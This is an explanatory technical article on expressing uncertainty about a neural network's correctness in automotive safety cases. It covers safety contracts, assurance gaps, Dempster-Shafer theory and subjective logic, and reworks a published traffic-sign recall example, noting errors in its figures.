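# Representing uncertainty about whether a neural network is correct, for use in safety cases

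## What a safety case must show about a neural network

A safety case, also called an assurance case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Standards and regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control have long required one, and new United Nations rules now require one for self-driving vehicles. Those vehicles rely on neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Developers usually summarise a network's performance with a test score, such as the percentage of images it classifies correctly. The score alone doesn't show how much is known about the network's correctness. Several methods express this explicitly. Subjective logic assigns a claim an *opinion*, which consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Evidential deep learning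 trains a network to output, along with each answer, a measure of the evidence behind it. Bayesian neural networks and ensembles provide something similar by comparing the answers of many versions of a network.

In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) give an example that shows why the score is not enough. They trained a network on a public set of German traffic-sign photographs and supposed that it served a highway pilot, a function that drives the car on a motorway and must hand control back to the driver where road works begin. The network recognised 470 of the 480 construction signs in the test set, a *recall* of 98%. Recall is the number of true positives (signs present and found) divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives (signs present and missed). It matters more here than most other scores because a missed construction sign can leave the car driving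 itself into road works, while a false alarm only hands control to the driver unnecessarily.

Herd and Burton call 98% a good value that is "certainly not sufficient", and then discuss how far it can be trusted. Another 480 photographs might have produced five misses, or 15. The photographs may not resemble the roads on which the car will drive. It is also unclear how a miss rate per photograph translates into dangerous situations per thousand kilometres, and the figure doesn't show which signs the network will miss.

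### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case as evidence plus a defensible argument supporting a claim about a system's safety in a particular operating context. Whoever writes the case breaks the top claim into smaller ones, often in a diagram, until each is small enough for a piece of evidence to support it directly. For the highway pilot, the top claim might be that the car returns control before road works with acceptable risk. A smaller claim would be that the network detects construction signs reliably on German motorways, and the 470 hits out of 480 would be evidence for that.

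"Claim" has a stricter meaning in this field than in ordinary speech. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) follows an international standard that defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that sets limits on the value of a well-defined property and on the uncertainty about whether the value falls within them. "Recall is at least 97%" is therefore incomplete as a claim, because it omits how sure the developers are that recall is that high. A test score alone does not supply this information.

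Safety is a property of the whole car. In *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020) write that machine-learning researchers often mistakenly think one could "make a neural network safe". Safety engineers start from hazards to the whole vehicle and derive requirements for its parts, ending with a requirement for the network, such as a maximum rate of missed pedestrians. Paterson and colleagues also separate safety from performance. If a network confuses a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph sign, the harm depends on the road and on the rest of the vehicle.

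The UN rules on automated driving that the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted in June 2026 give the safety argument considerable weight. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that manufacturers must demonstrate that an automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk and must keep monitoring its performance after release. The draft sent to the forum asked for a structured safety case of claims, arguments and supporting evidence, according to *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026). Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Where no fixed test is decisive, an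 assessor has to judge how strong the evidence is.

### The safety contract and two failure rates

Burton and several colleagues proposed in 2019 to write the requirement on a network as a contract, and his later work with Herd keeps that form. Let *i* be an input, such as a camera image, and *M(i)* the network's output for it. The developers state assumptions *A* about the conditions of use and a guarantee *G* about the output. The contract is then:

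for every input *i*: if *A(i)* holds, then *G(i, M(i))* holds.

For the highway pilot, *A* might restrict the inputs to images from a working camera on a motorway without snow, while *G* might require that the system never overlooks a construction sign. Conditions like those in *A* make up the *operational design domain*, in which the makers intend the system to operate. The contract doesn't cover inputs outside *A*, so another part of the vehicle must detect when the car has left the domain.

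No realistic network fulfils the contract for every input. Herd and Burton therefore define safety as a probability. Each input has some probability *P(i)* of turning up in the operational design domain. Safety is the share of the inputs meeting *A* on which *G* also holds, with each input weighted by that probability, and it must reach an acceptance criterion *AC*:

(sum of *P(i)* over inputs where *A* and *G* hold) ÷ (sum of *P(i)* over inputs where *A* holds) ≥ *AC*

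The left-hand side is the probability that the guarantee holds, given that the assumptions do. The acceptance criterion comes from outside the mathematics. Under the European Union's approval rules for automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, the manufacturer must show that the system will not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The requirement for each scenario matters because a single overall failure rate can hide a higher rate in some conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, give the example of a camera system that fails more often in heavy rain than in clear weather.

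Nobody can evaluate the formula directly, because it covers every input the car could meet. Developers instead compute the share of test samples meeting *A* on which a measurable property holds, such as correct classification. One minus this share is the measured failure rate, and one minus the share in the formula is the actual failure rate in operation. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* calls the unknown difference between these two rates the "assurance gap".

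Besides its limited sample size, the measurement differs from the formula in giving every test picture the same weight, though some conditions are much more common on the road than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network misses 1% of signs in daylight and 11% in rain at night. A test set with nine daylight pictures for every rainy night picture gives a failure rate of 2%, the familiar 98% recall. If the car encounters 30% of its signs on rainy nights, its actual failure rate is 4%. The car misses twice as many signs as the test suggested, even though the network is the same and every label is correct. Testing on more pictures in the same proportions would make the developers more confident in the 2% figure without correcting it.

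Developers also use the measurable property as a proxy for the guarantee *G*, which they usually cannot observe before release because it concerns hazardous actions by the vehicle. Paterson and colleagues describe a detector that identifies a road sign correctly but puts it in the wrong place. This would count as a success when measuring recall for sign classification, but the sign applies only to vehicles leaving the motorway, and a car that stops abruptly for it on the main carriageway may cause an accident.

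### Where the gap arises

The assurance gap is a case of *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more or better evidence can reduce. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome. For example, when a lorry hides half of a sign, the image may fit two different signs equally well, and further training would not settle which one it shows. The recall figure involves both kinds. Even if the developers knew that the network misses exactly 2% of signs, they could not say whether it would miss the next one, which is aleatoric uncertainty. Uncertainty about whether the true rate is 1%, 2% or 4% is epistemic, and further testing reduces it without making the network any better.

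Herd and Burton trace the gap to three layers, each dependent on the next: the model, the data, and the specification of the input space and task.

At the model layer, a network may behave differently on inputs that look almost alike. Aravantinos and Schlicht give the example of an image with a pedestrian and the same image with the pedestrian slightly shifted, for which a deep network may return two different results. A pass on one image is then weak evidence about the other. A trained network is software, and software ordinarily fails in a reproducible way, so engineers can find and fix the bug and have little need for a failure rate. But they cannot foresee how a small change in the input will affect a deep network, much as they cannot foresee how a microscopic difference in a piece of hardware will affect it. Aravantinos and Schlicht therefore treat the network's failures as random for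 practical purposes. The idea of a failure probability for a network depends on this argument, which seems reasonable, though it means the probability partly reflects what engineers don't know.

The data layer concerns whether the test pictures represent the conditions of use. Herd and Burton reproduce a modest description of driving conditions with seven features: time of day, fog, street condition, sky, rain, reflections and shadows on the road. Each feature has two to five values, which gives 960 combinations, some of them physically impossible. The test set had 480 pictures of construction signs, so it could have covered at most half of the combinations, even if every picture showed a different one. A single success in evening fog on an icy road, for example, would have shown very little. Testers often settle for covering every combination of values for any two or three features. Wrong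 labels and data from another country also widen the gap at this layer.

The specification may be incomplete. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* gives the example of a pedestrian detector whose developers don't fully understand what counts as a pedestrian. If they never considered a person on a skateboard, the training and test pictures may both lack one, in which case the omission won't lower the test score. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) calls this discrepancy between the intended and specified functions a "semantic gap". One remedy is to require the network to detect every obstacle, human or not, so that the definition of a pedestrian no longer matters.

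Numbers become less useful as the focus moves from the model to the specification. A confidence interval, the usual statistical range around an estimate, accounts for chance variation between samples. Judging how complete the evidence is requires a more subjective probability, and for conditions that nobody thought of there may be no defensible number. The same work concludes that a safety argument must combine quantitative evidence with qualitative reasoning. Herd, Heinemann, Kelly and Zacchi (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, also point out that shifts in the data, new requirements or changes in the surrounding technology can invalidate an argument that was sound at release.

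### The model and the single output

A safety case may need to address two kinds of correctness. The first is the model's correctness over its conditions of use, which is the probability in the contract formula. This is a single unknown number that stays the same from one image to the next as long as the network and its conditions of use do not change. The second is the correctness of a single output, such as whether an object the network has just labelled a speed limit is one. This must be judged for every image while the car is moving, without a correct answer to check against.

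Developers can know a network's recall without knowing whether a particular answer is correct, and vice versa. They may have established a recall of 98% over a hundred thousand pictures and still have good reason to doubt the answer for a sign half covered in mud. A network tested on only twenty pictures may classify a clean, well-lit sign correctly, but its developers would still know almost nothing about its recall.

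Counts are the natural starting point for representing uncertainty about the model's correctness. The numbers of successes and failures on the test set determine an opinion about the claim, or equivalently a *second-order distribution*, which is a probability distribution over the unknown probability of success. This distribution narrows as tests accumulate. For the correctness of a single output, a program has to compute a new value for each input, as evidential deep learning, Bayesian neural networks and ensembles do. Evidential networks can also express this value as belief and uncertainty, in the notation of subjective logic. However, their "evidence" is the output of a trained function, whereas the evidence in an opinion about recall is a count of observations.

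Aravantinos and Schlicht treat the uncertainty of a single output as a runtime safety mechanism, like the circuits that detect hardware faults. Developers first list the faults that matter, such as "car mistaken for a pedestrian". They then choose a threshold above which the uncertainty counts as a warning, and design a reaction, such as slowing down. A fault is either present or absent, so the exact uncertainty matters only in whether it exceeds the threshold. The exact value would also be hard to check, because if two detectors both find a pedestrian but attach different uncertainties, the labels can't be used to tell which uncertainty is right. Aravantinos and Schlicht consider it more promising to measure the share of faults that the warning catches, known in car safety as *diagnostic coverage*. This share is again a success rate over the conditions of use, with its own finite test set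 and assurance gap. A safety case that relies on uncertainty for single outputs therefore still needs a claim about how well the warning works across the whole domain.

Most classifiers already attach a number to each answer, and it is tempting to use that number for either purpose. The last layer of the network produces a raw value *a* for each class, called a logit, and the *softmax* function turns the logits into positive scores that add up to 1:

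score of class *c* = exp(*a* of class *c*) ÷ (sum of exp(*a*) over all classes)

The result has the form of a probability, but training does little to make it an accurate one. Developers usually label each training image with probability 1 for the correct class and 0 for all the others, even when the image is barely legible. Training reduces the deviation from these targets, which, as Aravantinos and Schlicht explain, pushes the network towards overconfident scores. The formula also discards information, because the scores depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 3 and 1 give scores of about 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 103 and 101. The scores for the known classes must add up to 1 even for an image unlike anything in the training data, and sometimes one class receives nearly all of that total.

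A high score also does not support a claim about the model as a whole. A network could average 0.99 on its chosen answers across a test set and still have poor recall, which developers would discover only by comparing those answers with the correct labels. Labelled data can also improve the scores. In *temperature scaling*, developers rescale the logits by a constant that they can fit on separate labelled data, and experiments show that the new scores are somewhat better for detecting wrong classifications. Trust in a rescaled score then comes from those labelled data and is weaker for inputs that do not resemble them.

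## How an opinion represents belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A softmax score, like any single probability, doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2013) compares two events that someone might give a probability of 0.5: a fair coin landing heads, and life existing on a planet in a particular solar system. The coin's probability is well established, while the planet's is close to a guess. An opinion represents this difference by assigning part of its weight to uncertainty. The idea comes from an older theory of evidence, and a well-known objection to that theory helps explain why subjective logic has several rules for combining evidence.

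### From belief functions to subjective logic

In the late 1960s the statistician Arthur Dempster published articles on upper and lower probabilities, which give a range for a probability when the data do not determine a single value. Glenn Shafer developed this work into a theory of degrees of belief, which he published as a book in 1976. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, Shafer (2016) recalls that hardly anyone else took up the theory until researchers in artificial intelligence discovered it in 1981. One of them, Jeff Barnett, named it the Dempster-Shafer theory.

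Ordinary probability spreads a total weight of 1 over single possibilities. In Dempster-Shafer theory the weight, called *belief mass*, can also go to groups of possibilities. Suppose a speed-limit sign reads 30, 50 or 80, and dirt covers part of the first digit, so that it looks like a 3 or an 8. An observer might put a mass of 0.7 on "30 or 80", without dividing it between the two, and leave 0.3 on "30, 50 or 80", which rules nothing out. The *belief* in a statement is the total mass that implies it, and its *plausibility* is the total mass compatible with it. In this example, "50" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.3. "30" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, and "not 30" also has a belief of 0. Probabilities cannot express this ignorance, because a low probability for a statement means a high one for its negation.

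Shafer traces the simplest case to rules for testimony that Bishop George Hooper published in 1699. Suppose a witness who is reliable with probability 0.8 reports an event. The report justifies a belief of 0.8 that the event happened. The other 0.2 stays uncommitted, because a report from an unreliable witness is no evidence either way. If a second, independent witness of the same reliability reports the same event, the probability that both are unreliable is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the belief rises to 0.96.

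*Dempster's rule of combination* extends this reasoning to any two sets of masses, *m₁* and *m₂*. It multiplies each mass in the first set by each mass in the second and assigns the product to whatever the two groups have in common. If they have nothing in common, the product counts towards the conflict *K*. The rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest so that it adds up to 1:

combined mass on *X* = (sum of *m₁(Y)* · *m₂(Z)* over all *Y* and *Z* whose overlap is exactly *X*) ÷ (1 − *K*)

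Shafer's book allows this only for "entirely distinct bodies of evidence".

In 1979 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh produced a counterexample. Two equally reliable doctors examine a patient. The first assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The second assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. Multiplying the masses gives four products:

| First doctor | Second doctor | Product | Outcome |
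|---|---|---|---|
| meningitis, 0.99 | concussion, 0.99 | 0.9801 | conflict |
| meningitis, 0.99 | tumour, 0.01 | 0.0099 | conflict |
| tumour, 0.01 | concussion, 0.99 | 0.0099 | conflict |
| tumour, 0.01 | tumour, 0.01 | 0.0001 | tumour |

The conflict *K* is 0.9999, so the combined mass on a tumour is 0.0001 ÷ (1 − 0.9999) = 1. A tumour is therefore certain under the rule, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

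In *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, Dezert, Tchamova and Han tried to settle the matter with an electronic circuit. They used a version of the example with masses of 0.9 and 0.1, and represented each doctor by a branch of the circuit and each diagnosis by the current through one of three lamps. With both branches on, the lamps for meningitis and concussion each drew about 45% of the current and the tumour lamp about 10%, which is the average of the two doctors' masses. They conclude that Dempster's rule disagrees with nature. However, currents feeding the same lamp add up because of how the circuit is wired, so the result is little help in deciding how to weigh medical evidence.

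Jøsang argues that the doctors' case calls for a different rule. He applies Zadeh's numbers to two friends choosing among three films. Each strongly prefers a different film and assigns 0.01 to the third. Dempster's rule selects the third film with certainty, which is sensible because it is the only one both are willing to watch. The rule is suited to combining constraints, but Jøsang recommends averaging for the doctors' case.

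The zeros in the example also matter. The first doctor declares concussion impossible by assigning it no mass, and the second does the same with meningitis. In another version of the film example, Jøsang has each friend lower the mass on their favourite to 0.98 and leave 0.01 uncommitted. The combined mass on the shared film then drops from 1 to 0.015, and each friend's favourite receives 0.49. The paradox therefore comes partly from the inputs. Even so, a rule is risky in a safety case if its result can change this much when each source leaves 1% of its mass uncommitted.

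Subjective logic, which Jøsang has developed since the 1990s, keeps the uncommitted mass and adds a base rate. It has separate operators for independent evidence, shared evidence and constraints. The operator for constraints extends Dempster's rule. The user has to decide which situation applies.

### The binomial opinion

A *binomial opinion* concerns a statement *x* that is either true or false. It has four components, each between 0 and 1. Belief *b* is the mass supporting *x*, disbelief *d* is the mass against it, and uncertainty *u* is the mass committed to neither. These three add up to 1. The fourth component, the *base rate* *a*, is the probability given to *x* before there is any evidence. It determines how much of the uncertainty counts in favour of *x* when someone needs a single number, the *projected probability*:

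*P* = *b* + *a* · *u*

An opinion with *u* = 0 is an ordinary probability. Jøsang calls such an opinion dogmatic, because justifying it would take infinitely many observations. An opinion with *u* = 1 expresses complete ignorance.

When the evidence consists of *r* successes and *s* failures, the opinion follows from the counts:

*b* = *r* ÷ (*r* + *s* + *W*)

*d* = *s* ÷ (*r* + *s* + *W*)

*u* = *W* ÷ (*r* + *s* + *W*)

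The *prior weight* *W* is the number of imaginary observations that the prior counts for, usually 2. The base rate divides them into *aW* imaginary successes and (1 − *a*)*W* imaginary failures. Substituting the formulas for *b* and *u* into the projected probability gives

*P* = (*r* + *aW*) ÷ (*r* + *s* + *W*)

With *a* = 0.5 and *W* = 2, this becomes (*r* + 1) ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2). Herd and Heinemann point out that this is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that the next trial succeeds.

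The same counts define a *Beta distribution*, a second-order distribution over the unknown success probability *p*. Its height at each value of *p* is proportional to

*p*^(*α* − 1) · (1 − *p*)^(*β* − 1), where *α* = *r* + *aW* and *β* = *s* + (1 − *a*)*W*

The mean of the beta distribution, *α* ÷ (*α* + *β*), equals the projected probability. When *W* = 2, *a* = 0.5 and there are no observations, *α* and *β* are both 1. The distribution is then flat, so every success probability is equally credible.

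The mapping also works in reverse, with *r* = *Wb* ÷ *u* and *s* = *Wd* ÷ *u*. Jøsang's standard example is the opinion *b* = 0.2, *d* = 0.5, *u* = 0.3 with a base rate of 0.6. Its projected probability is 0.38, and it corresponds to about 1.3 successes and 3.3 failures. An expert who stated this opinion without counting anything would be claiming the equivalent of fewer than five observations.

The table compares three bodies of evidence that all have a projected probability of 0.5, to show what information the extra components add. It uses *W* = 2 and *a* = 0.5, and the last column gives the range that contains the middle 95% of the Beta distribution.

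| Successes, failures | *b* | *d* | *u* | *P* | Beta distribution | Middle 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Beta(1, 1) | 0.025 to 0.975 |
| 5, 5 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.5 | Beta(6, 6) | 0.23 to 0.77 |
| 500, 500 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.002 | 0.5 | Beta(501, 501) | 0.47 to 0.53 |

The uncertainty mass covers only epistemic uncertainty, so it shrinks from row to row even though the next outcome stays as hard to predict.

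A very small *u* can accompany an error margin of several percentage points, so it is a mistake to read *u* as a margin of error. In Dempster-Shafer theory, *b* and *b* + *u* are the belief and plausibility of *x*, and Dezert and his co-authors note that people classically interpret such values as lower and upper bounds on a probability. In the last row those bounds would be 0.499 and 0.501, a range about 30 times narrower than the one from the Beta distribution. The ranges differ because *u* is roughly inversely proportional to the number of observations, whereas the width of the Beta range is roughly inversely proportional to its square root.

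An opinion also depends on which statement it is about. The counts in the last row give a belief of 0.499 that the next trial will succeed, but they make it almost certain that the success probability exceeds 0.4, since nearly all of the Beta distribution lies above that value. Similarly, a count of detected signs gives an opinion on whether the network will detect another such sign, while the probability that recall is at least 97% is the share of the Beta distribution above 0.97.

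### The opinion triangle

Jøsang draws a binomial opinion as a point in an equilateral triangle. The bottom left corner represents full disbelief, the bottom right full belief and the top full uncertainty. The height of the point is the uncertainty *u*, and the base represents ordinary probabilities from 0 to 1. To find the projected probability *P*, one marks the base rate on the base and draws a line to it from the top corner. A parallel line through the opinion point meets the base at *P*.

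With a base rate of 0.5 these lines are vertical, and the three opinions in the table lie directly above one another. The first is at the top corner, the second a sixth of the way up, and the third almost on the base. Adding evidence moves the point down, and if there are more successes than failures, it also moves to the right.

### More than two outcomes

A sign classifier has many possible answers, and a *multinomial opinion* assigns a belief mass to each. If outcome *i* has occurred *rᵢ* times, then

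*bᵢ* = *rᵢ* ÷ (*W* + sum of all *r*)

*u* = *W* ÷ (*W* + sum of all *r*)

Each outcome has its own base rate *aᵢ*, and its projected probability is *bᵢ* + *aᵢ* · *u*. The matching second-order distribution is the *Dirichlet distribution*, which generalises the Beta distribution to several outcomes and has one parameter per outcome, *αᵢ* = *rᵢ* + *aᵢW*. Evidential deep learning trains a network to output Dirichlet parameters.

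Jøsang gives the example of an urn containing balls with three different markings. Someone draws eight balls with replacement and gets six with the first marking and one with each of the others. With *W* = 2, the beliefs are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, and the uncertainty *u* is 0.2. With equal base rates, the projected probability of the first marking is 0.6 + 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67.

*W* is hard to choose when there are many outcomes. With *k* outcomes and equal base rates, the prior is uniform only if *W* = *k*. For 100 outcomes, this means 100 imaginary observations, so an outcome that has occurred in all of 100 real trials still has a projected probability of only about 0.5. With *W* = 2 it is 0.98, which seems far more reasonable, but the prior is no longer uniform. In 2022, Jøsang and two colleagues proposed a compromise in which the weight starts at *k* and quickly falls towards 2 as evidence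 accumulates.

A multinomial opinion assigns mass only to single outcomes and leaves the rest uncommitted. Jøsang also defines *hyper opinions*, which can assign mass to groups of outcomes such as "30 or 80", as in Dempster-Shafer theory.

### Cumulative fusion and shared evidence

Suppose two teams test the same network on separate sets of signs. Team A records eight successes and two failures, and team B records 18 successes and two failures. If the test sets are independent samples from the same conditions, the natural way to combine the results is to add the counts, which gives 26 successes and four failures. *Cumulative fusion* does this directly with the opinions:

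*b* = (*b*ᴬ*u*ᴮ + *b*ᴮ*u*ᴬ) ÷ (*u*ᴬ + *u*ᴮ − *u*ᴬ*u*ᴮ)

*u* = *u*ᴬ*u*ᴮ ÷ (*u*ᴬ + *u*ᴮ − *u*ᴬ*u*ᴮ)

Team A's uncertainty is 2 ÷ 12 and team B's is 2 ÷ 22. The formula combines these into 0.0625, or 2 ÷ 32, which is the uncertainty for all 30 trials together. This is ordinary Bayesian updating in another notation. The formula adds the two teams' observations but counts the prior only once, whereas adding the parameters of the two Beta distributions would count it twice.

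If both teams had tested the network on the same ten signs, each recording eight successes and two failures, cumulative fusion would produce 16 successes and four failures. The uncertainty would fall from 0.167 to 0.091, although the second team had learned nothing new. For such cases Jøsang defines *averaging fusion*, which takes the mean of the counts and leaves two identical opinions unchanged. Its drawback is that when three or more opinions are combined in pairs, the result depends on the order. If the test sets overlap only partly, neither operator is right, and Jøsang refers to a hybrid of the two.

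The operators can give considerably different results. For two reports, each with a belief of 0.8, no disbelief and an uncertainty of 0.2, averaging leaves the belief at 0.8, cumulative fusion raises it to 0.89, and Dempster's rule raises it to 0.96, as it did for Hooper's two witnesses. The last two results differ because the belief stands for different things. For the witnesses, 0.8 is the probability that each is reliable, and one reliable witness is enough to establish that the event happened. With *W* = 2, a belief of 0.8 from test results stands for eight successes, which do not guarantee a ninth.

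You cannot tell from an opinion which operator is appropriate, because *b*, *d* and *u* do not show where the evidence came from. The problem can also arise within a single test set. A hundred consecutive frames from one video contain much less information than a hundred photographs from different roads, but the formulas give them the same weight. Herd and Heinemann's method fuses results from successive stretches of driving. They assume that these stretches are independent and leave modelling correlations to future work.

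### What an opinion adds to a Beta distribution

Once *W* and *a* are fixed, each opinion with some uncertainty corresponds to exactly one Beta distribution, so a Beta distribution can express any state of knowledge that the notation can. Some Beta distributions have no corresponding opinion. With *W* = 2 and *a* = 0.5, for example, Beta(0.5, 0.5), a common prior in statistics, would require −0.5 successes and −0.5 failures.

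The value of *u* also depends on how much of the distribution is attributed to the prior and how much to data. The same distribution over the success probability, Beta(6, 6), can represent five successes and five failures with *W* = 2, in which case *u* is 0.17, or four successes and four failures with *W* = 4, in which case *u* is 0.33. A reader cannot tell how many observations *u* represents without knowing *W*.

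The same dependence applies to two terms in recent work on safety arguments. Herd and Heinemann distinguish *first-order confidence*, the share of an opinion committed to belief or disbelief, from *second-order confidence*, the narrowness of its Beta distribution. They describe these as complementary. The first is simply 1 − *u*. The second follows from the variance of the Beta distribution, which is *P*(1 − *P*) ÷ (*α* + *β* + 1). Since *α* + *β* equals *W* ÷ *u*, this can be written as

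variance = *P*(1 − *P*) · *u* ÷ (*W* + *u*)

With *W* fixed, the projected probability and the uncertainty mass therefore determine the width. The two confidences can still differ. With 49 successes and 49 failures, *u* is 0.02 and the standard deviation of the Beta distribution is 0.050. With 97 successes and one failure, *u* is again 0.02 but the standard deviation is only 0.014, because the distribution is narrower when its mean is near 1. Both confidences come from the same counts, so a safety case should not present them as two independent reasons for trust.

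An opinion has components that people can read. In Jøsang's example, an analyst infers a neighbouring country's plans from its troop movements. "No aggression" has the highest projected probability, 0.54, ahead of minor operations at 0.31 and invasion at 0.15. But the opinion shows that the belief in "no aggression" is zero. Its probability comes entirely from multiplying a base rate of 0.7 by an uncertainty of 0.77, and the little firm evidence available supports the two hostile plans. A list of probabilities would not show this, although a statistician could recover it from the Dirichlet distribution and the prior.

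Besides fusion, the operators on opinions include trust discounting, multiplication and conditional deduction, which let an analyst carry uncertainty through an argument without handling the distributions themselves. Some operators have no Bayesian counterpart. Herd and Heinemann use one that moves belief to disbelief when a monitored system violates a threshold. This penalizes the system more than adding the failures to the counts would, and they explicitly call the update non-Bayesian.

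People have long disagreed about whether such departures are acceptable. Shafer quotes John Pratt, who in 1986 called procedures that conflict with Bayesian decision theory incoherent. Shafer sees each calculus as a tool that may or may not give persuasive results for a particular problem. On this view, an operator without a Bayesian justification needs some other argument for its use, such as that its users have deliberately chosen to react strongly to warning signs.

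### Choosing the base rate and the prior weight

With the usual base rate of 0.5, an opinion based on no evidence projects to a probability of 0.5, so a system nobody has examined would be given a 50% chance of being safe. Jøsang notes the same difficulty in medicine, where a base rate of 0.5 would give every new patient a 50% chance of having a particular infection. Doctors can replace the 0.5 with the disease's frequency in the population. Developers of a new neural network seldom have a record of how often similar safety claims turned out to be true, so their base rate is largely a judgement. A base rate of zero is the most cautious choice, because the projected probability then equals the belief.

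The choice of *W* and *a* matters considerably when tests are few. After ten successes and no failures, the projected probability is 0.92 with *W* = 2 and a base rate *a* = 0.5. It falls to 0.83 if the base rate is zero, and to 0.75 if the base rate stays at 0.5 but *W* rises to 10. A larger *W* makes the opinion respond more slowly to evidence, which is cautious when the base rate is low but incautious when the base rate is high and failures begin to appear.

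The base rate *a* can change the projected probability *P* by at most *u*, which shrinks with more testing. After 1,000 successes and no failures, changing *a* from 0 to 1 raises *P* by only 0.002, but that is a large difference for a failure rate. With the same test results, the projected probability of failure is about one in 1,000 if *a* = 0.5 and about two in a million, or 500 times lower, if *a* = 0.999.

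## Turning test results into an opinion about the model

Developers choose the base rate and the prior weight, but the counts come from tests, which can have flaws that the counts do not show. In their study of the traffic-sign network, Herd and Burton try to account for such flaws in the opinion. They form an opinion from the 470 construction signs found and 10 missed, then weaken it twice, once for poor calibration and once for gaps in the test data. Both times they use an operator called *trust discounting*, which removes far more evidence than the published figures suggest.

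### The opinion about recall

Herd and Burton trained a ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network with 18 layers, to sort traffic signs into 43 classes. It classified 98% of the 12,629 test pictures correctly. Recall for construction signs depends only on the 480 pictures that show one, so most of the test set provides no evidence about it. With the usual prior weight of 2, the counts give

*b* = 470 ÷ 482 = 0.975

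*d* = 10 ÷ 482 = 0.021

*u* = 2 ÷ 482 = 0.004

The matching second-order distribution is Beta(471, 11). Herd and Burton give its 95% interval as 0.956 to 0.991 and suggest using the lower end as a cautious estimate of recall instead of the measured 98%.

Those limits belong to the 99% interval. The 95% interval of Beta(471, 11) runs from 0.962 to 0.989. Two accounts from the same group give lower bounds consistent with this. *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, a summary by Fraunhofer IKS, where Herd works, gives 96%. *A deductive approach to safety assurance* (Herd, Zacchi and Burton, 2024) gives 0.964 for a similar network that found 500 signs and missed 10. The error makes the published estimate more cautious than its label implies, and it also affects the later steps.

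### Trust discounting

Trust discounting comes from reasoning about advice. Suppose that A has an opinion about some statement, and B has no evidence except what A reports. B also has an opinion about whether A is trustworthy. If *t* is B's belief in A's trustworthiness, B's opinion about the statement is

*b* = *t* · *b*ᴬ

*d* = *t* · *d*ᴬ

*u* = 1 − *t* · (*b*ᴬ + *d*ᴬ)

Belief and disbelief are both multiplied by *t*, and uncertainty increases by the total amount they lose. The reasoning is the same as for Hooper's witness, whose report is no evidence either way if he is unreliable. The result is the same whether B has good reason to think A unreliable or knows nothing about A, because the formulas use only the belief *t*.

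Herd and Burton apply this to measurements. "A" is whoever measured recall, and "B" is whoever measured something that affects how much to trust the recall figure. Each further check extends the chain and multiplies belief and disbelief by another factor.

### Discounting for calibration and coverage

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. Herd and Burton measure calibration with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the score for a class and the outcome, which is 1 if the picture belongs to the class and 0 if it does not. A construction sign that receives a score of 0.9 contributes 0.01, and one that receives 0.3 contributes 0.49. They report a total of 2.148 over the 480 construction signs, an average of about 0.004, and treat this error as disbelief in the network's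 calibration:

*d* = 2.148 ÷ 482 = 0.0045

*u* = 2 ÷ 482 = 0.0041

*b* = 1 − *d* − *u* = 0.991

The paper gives this opinion as (0.995, 0.004, 0.0002). The text says that the calculation uses the 480 construction signs, but the formula does not give an uncertainty of 0.0002 for that number. The error probably came from using the whole test set, since dividing 2 by 12,631, the size of that set plus the prior weight, gives 0.0002.

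Herd and Burton discount the recall opinion by the printed calibration opinion and get (0.971, 0.021, 0.01), with a lower bound of 0.94. The corrected calibration opinion gives (0.967, 0.021, 0.013). Its 95% interval also starts at about 0.94, because the printed uncertainty is too small and the printed interval is too wide, and these two errors happen to cancel.

The next discount is for *coverage*, the share of combinations of driving conditions that appear in at least one test picture. Herd and Burton tried values from 99.999% down to 90% instead of measuring coverage. The lower bound stays at 0.94 for the highest values, then falls to 0.91 at 99% coverage and 0.70 at 90%. They conclude that a safety engineer should assume a recall of at most 94%.

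The table gives the paper's published lower bounds next to a recalculation from its formulas. All figures except the published bounds are new calculations. The last two rows use a belief in coverage of 0.99 or 0.9, and the number of observations is *W* ÷ *u* − *W*, which inverts the mapping from counts to uncertainty.

| Opinion about recall | *b* | *d* | *u* | Observations it stands for | 95% lower bound, recalculated | Lower bound, published |
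|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the counts | 0.975 | 0.021 | 0.004 | 480 | 0.96 | 0.956 |
| After calibration | 0.967 | 0.021 | 0.013 | 155 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| With 99% coverage | 0.957 | 0.020 | 0.023 | 87 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| With 90% coverage | 0.870 | 0.019 | 0.111 | 16 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

### How much evidence the discount removes

Herd and Burton call the result of the calibration check fairly good. It leaves less than 1% distrust, yet it removes two thirds of the evidence. The resulting opinion is the same as if the model had found about 152 signs and missed three. At 90% coverage, it is the same as if developers had tested the model on 16 pictures.

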